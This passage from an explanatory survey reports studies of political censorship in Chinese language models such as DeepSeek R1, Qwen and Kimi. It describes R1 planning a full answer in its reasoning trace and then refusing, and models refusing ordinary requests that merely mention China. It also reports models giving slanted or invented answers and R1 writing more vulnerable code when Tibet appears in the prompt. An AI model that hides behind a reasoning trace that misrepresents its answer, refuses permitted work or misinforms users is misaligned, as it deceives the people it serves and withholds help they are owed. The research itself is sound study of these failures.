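R1 also shows the opposite pattern, reasoning at length and then refusing. The American security company CrowdStrike describes this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It tested the raw 671-billion-parameter R1 to avoid the safeguards on DeepSeek's app and API. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a short description of the customer, such as "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. With 121 descriptions and five runs of each prompt, it collected 30,250 responses per model.

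R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. When R1 refused, its reasoning trace contained a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code. Sometimes the trace also included a statement that Falun Gong was sensitive, followed by a decision to help anyway. Yet the answer was only a one-line apology. The model had learned to refuse at the point where it moves from the trace to the answer. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", although the raw weights contain no separate switch.

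CrowdStrike's results are more direct evidence of trained-in censorship than R1dacted's, because CrowdStrike states that it tested the full R1 without outside filters. The programming tasks had nothing to do with politics, so R1's censorship isn't confined to direct questions about politics. CrowdStrike adds that the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama behaved similarly and was often more biased.

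CrowdStrike's main finding was that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company suggests that the increase is an unintended side effect of political training. An AI judge rated the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

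Even a full trace followed by a full answer may not be truthful. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked R1-0528, a later version of R1, 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics with reasoning switched on. An AI judge compared the answers with a list of facts and scored them below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. The researchers chose the questions because a Qwen model answered them badly, so the score does not represent R1-0528's answers on Chinese politics in general. They considered the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama but left it out because it produced falsehoods much less often than R1.

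In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared R1's reasoning traces with its answers through DeepSeek's official API. Between February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive. The API rejected four prompts with the error "Content Exists Risk" and returned nothing for another eight. The four errors show that DeepSeek filtered its API as well as its website, though far less often on these prompts than on the questions Ablove and colleagues asked.

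In another 72 cases, about 11%, the trace contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. This mismatch didn't occur in any of the 20 unrelated control topics, but with so few controls, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no cases even if the true rate were the same. A service filter might have caused some of the mismatches, but CrowdStrike's results show that R1 can contradict its own trace without one.

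Qiu and colleagues also passed each trace to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "objective", "dimension" and "comment" appeared in V3's replies but were often missing from R1's. The researchers interpret this as suppression, but a model might use such words to plan a commentary, and V3 was responding to R1's planning notes. Their absence from R1's finished answers may therefore not be a sign of suppression.

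Qiu and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with R1dacted, in which R1 left its trace empty on almost every sensitive question. Apart from the 12 blocked or blank cases, every trace they collected contained at least one word from the topic. They suggest that R1dacted's high censorship rates came from distilled Qwen models, but in that audit the high rates came from the full R1, and the distilled models censored almost nothing. The results may differ because asking R1 to "comment" on a topic has a different effect from asking a direct question, or because DeepSeek's API formatted the prompt in a way that encouraged reasoning. The studies also used different criteria for censorship. R1dacted would count a template answer that mentioned Taiwan as censored, while Qiu and colleagues' keyword test would pass it.

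## Qwen, Kimi and later Chinese models

Of the named models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B shows the clearest contrast between downloaded weights and an official service. QwQ is a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. *R1dacted* tested it on all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. The paper found the same model "significantly stricter" on Alibaba's official website.

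The paper gives no figure for the website and doesn't say how many prompts the researchers tried there. A figure would have been unusually useful for QwQ because w (the share of answers that the weights suppress) is only about 0.001, so almost anything suppressed on the website must come from the service. If the website had suppressed 20% of the prompts, for example, f (the share of the remaining answers that the filter blocks) would also have been almost exactly 20%. The likely cause of the website's suppression is the filter that Ablove and colleagues observed there in March 2025, although a hidden system prompt could also have made the model refuse more often.

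The figure of 13 shows how far QwQ shares R1's sensitivities, but it may understate QwQ's own. The questions were chosen for R1, so they could not include any that R1 answers and Qwen refuses. Qwen models do have sensitive topics. Casademunt and colleagues drew their 90 questions from those on which Qwen3-32B, a later open-weight model, produced the most falsehoods.

The other weakness is that the figure of 13 includes only clear refusals, which made up a small part of R1's own censorship. *R1dacted* says that QwQ showed no strong pattern of censorship, which suggests that template answers were uncommon, but it gives no count of them.

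In one of the 13 refusals, QwQ censored itself in its reasoning trace. Asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, it first went through the events from the first protests in April 1989 to the killings of 3–4 June. It then wrote that it could not discuss sensitive topics about China's internal affairs, and planned a polite refusal. A search only for empty traces would have missed this case.

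### Error codes from Qwen3 Max

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models, including a newer Qwen model, ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and teaches at National Taiwan University. Ko sent all the requests through OpenRouter, a company that passes each request to a provider hosting the chosen model. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) and avoid evasions and phrases such as "inalienable part" of China.

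| Model | Passed in Chinese (of 10) | Passed in English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 (French) | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (American) | 10 | 10 |

Qwen3 Max answered some questions by calling Taiwan a province of the People's Republic of China. For several others, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?", the API returned an HTTP 400 error instead of an answer.

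A web server sends the code HTTP 400 when it rejects a request as invalid. A language model only produces text, so the code must have come from other software. A formatting mistake is unlikely because Ko's other questions to the same model got through. Qwen's website had rejected some questions in a similar way in March 2025. Ko also interprets the errors as the work of a filter on the server that blocks questions before they reach the model. If the API delivers its answers in one piece, the filter could instead check the model's finished answer and discard it.

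Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3 Max, so nobody outside the company can find out what the model would have written in answer to a blocked question. Testers can put such a question to a self-hosted copy of R1, but they can reach Qwen3 Max only through a service, so they can measure h (the share that the whole service suppresses) but not w. Using an open Qwen model as a stand-in would repeat the mistake that early testers made with the distilled versions of R1.

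The score of zero therefore combines both kinds of censorship in unknown proportions, since Ko doesn't say how many of the ten questions produced errors. The scores also reflect more than censorship. The French model Mistral Large 3 scored worse than China's MiniMax M2, presumably without any influence from Chinese regulators. An answer that called Taiwan's status disputed could fail just for not affirming Taiwan's sovereignty.

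R1's zero is easier to attribute to training. Ko reports that the model's reasoning traces contained the official position, including the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". A filter would not normally produce such text. However, OpenRouter uses various hosts, and Ko doesn't identify the one that served R1, which could have added a system prompt. Ko lists the lack of a self-hosted test among the study's limitations.

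### CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a more systematic evaluation of slanted answers. It tested R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 alongside four American models. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

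In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that Moonshot AI had released the month before. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

The score is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model endorses in its answers. An answer that endorsed one of four talking points would presumably score 25%. Kimi's score of 26% could mean that it endorsed every talking point on about a quarter of the questions, or about a quarter of the talking points on every question, so it doesn't mean that Kimi censored 26% of the questions. A bare refusal endorses nothing, so a model that refused everything might look uncensored unless CAISI scores refusals separately. Whether it does is unclear from its summary of the results. For these reasons, the score can't be used as w in the formula.

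CAISI warns that Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% are not directly comparable, because it added questions and talking points between the two evaluations. The scores therefore don't show that Kimi is twice as censored as V3.1. CAISI did retest R1-0528 on the larger set, so that model can be fairly compared with Kimi, and the two scored about the same in Chinese.

Neither of CAISI's 2025 summaries explains how it ran the models, so it is unclear whether these scores describe the weights alone. TechRepublic infers that the censorship is built in because the weights "run locally", but CAISI may have tested a hosted version. The best indication of its method comes from a later report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for which CAISI downloaded the weights of models by DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese company, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use the developers' APIs or third-party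 hosts, which it cautions might give different results. If CAISI ran the models the same way in 2025, its scores reflect censorship trained into the weights, without any filtering by a hosting service.

CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed 8-bit form, since Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. This was a sensible precaution, because compression had brought refusals back in one of Perplexity's retrained models. A tester who compared full-precision weights with a compressed hosted model could mistake an effect of compression for a filter on the service.

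CAISI has not published political results from this setup. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security, and safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. CAISI (2026) also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, but tested only its abilities in areas such as programming, science and mathematics. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute covers only cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI's September report on GLM-5.3 also assesses cyber capabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the American AI company Anthropic. Kimi K2 Thinking therefore seems to be the newest Chinese model for which CAISI has published a censorship score.

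### Censorship changes between versions

Results for an older model don't reliably apply to a newer one, even from the same company. China Media Project (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released by June 2025. The model consistently gave template answers to sensitive questions about China. China Media Project saw this as part of a growing alignment with the government's demands.

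By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek's censorship rose and then fell. In December 2025 CAISI still described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although by then it had also tested V3.1, released three months later. V3.1 can answer with or without reasoning first, so the difference may be partly due to the type of model as well as a change of policy.

Version differences are harder to control for when a hosted service gives only a product name. "DeepSeek Chat" in Ko's table has no version number, and the model behind such a name can change without notice. If someone compares a downloaded copy of R1 from January 2025 with an official service that has moved to R1-0528, the service will probably look more censored even if it has no filter. If the service runs a less censored version than the downloaded one, its filter might look weaker than it is.

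### The language of the prompt

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7% in English and 26% in Chinese. A tester who questioned the self-hosted model in English and the official app in Chinese could therefore mistake the effect of language for that of a filter. V3.1 had a smaller gap in the same direction. R1dacted similarly found that R1 censored nearly all of the paper's selected prompts in Chinese, but far fewer of them in Korean and Farsi.

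Ko found the opposite for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 2.5 each passed one fewer question in English than in Chinese, while MiniMax M2 passed one more. Ko suggests that developers may have deliberately tuned the models' English answers to spread Chinese propaganda abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The evidence for it is thin, even for DeepSeek Chat. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046 for that model, but uses an approximate test that works poorly when only four questions differ. The exact version gives 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

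The script may also affect the answers. Ko's Chinese questions were all in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan, and a model may have learned to associate them with Taiwanese sources and opinions. Ko did not test Simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China.

A third set of tests, described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots. The chatbots responded to questions in English, French and Japanese with almost the same refusals and official positions as in Mandarin. If the tests used the companies' own apps, filters could have hidden differences between languages that exist in the weights. The choice of topics could also explain the similarity, since a model may censor answers about Tiananmen in every language but answers about lesser scandals only in Chinese.

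### Changing only the country in a request

An overly cautious model might refuse questions about Chinese politics because they mention protest or violence, rather than because they concern China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by keeping each request the same and changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. They tested ten models developed in the United States, in China and by the open-weight community.

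The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. General caution can't explain this, because a generally cautious model should refuse requests about organising a protest wherever the protest takes place. The overall difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was less reliable and depended on which models the researchers included.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it favoured or opposed the government. Helping people organise mattered more, and the Chinese models refused such requests more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were less selective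 than those censors, since they also refused some criticism that involved no organising.

This design is good at showing what the censorship targets, but it can't show whether the censorship comes from the trained model or from something added around it, such as a keyword filter, because either can react to the word "China". Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the two. They also report that the gap between China and other settings appears in open-weight models, which makes training a plausible cause. The evidence would be stronger if they had run the models from downloaded weights with no filter or added system prompt.

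They also found that the models refused less and deflected more in Chinese, steering away from the request without openly declining it. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the form of censorship depends on how a model is deployed. The difference could equally come from training, which can make one set of weights respond differently in different languages.

### Censorship without a refusal

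Counting only refusals makes a model look less censored in Chinese if it refuses in English but changes the subject in Chinese. The answers models do give may also be unreliable. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) reports that when Chinese models did answer, their replies were significantly shorter than those of other models. The replies disputed the question's premise, left out important facts or invented new ones. Qwen3-32B also invented facts in the study by Casademunt and colleagues. It sometimes answered correctly, so ignorance can't explain all of its errors.

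A comparison can be far off if the tester treats the two sides differently. Suppose the self-hosted model refuses 5% of questions and gives slanted answers to another 25%, so w is 0.3. The official service suppresses 40% in total, counting refusals, slanted answers and blocks, so the formula gives an f of about 0.14. If the tester counts only refusals from the self-hosted model but all three kinds of suppression from the official service, w appears to be 0.05 and f about 0.37. The filter would then seem more than twice as strong as it is, because the tester has attributed the model's own slanted answers to it.
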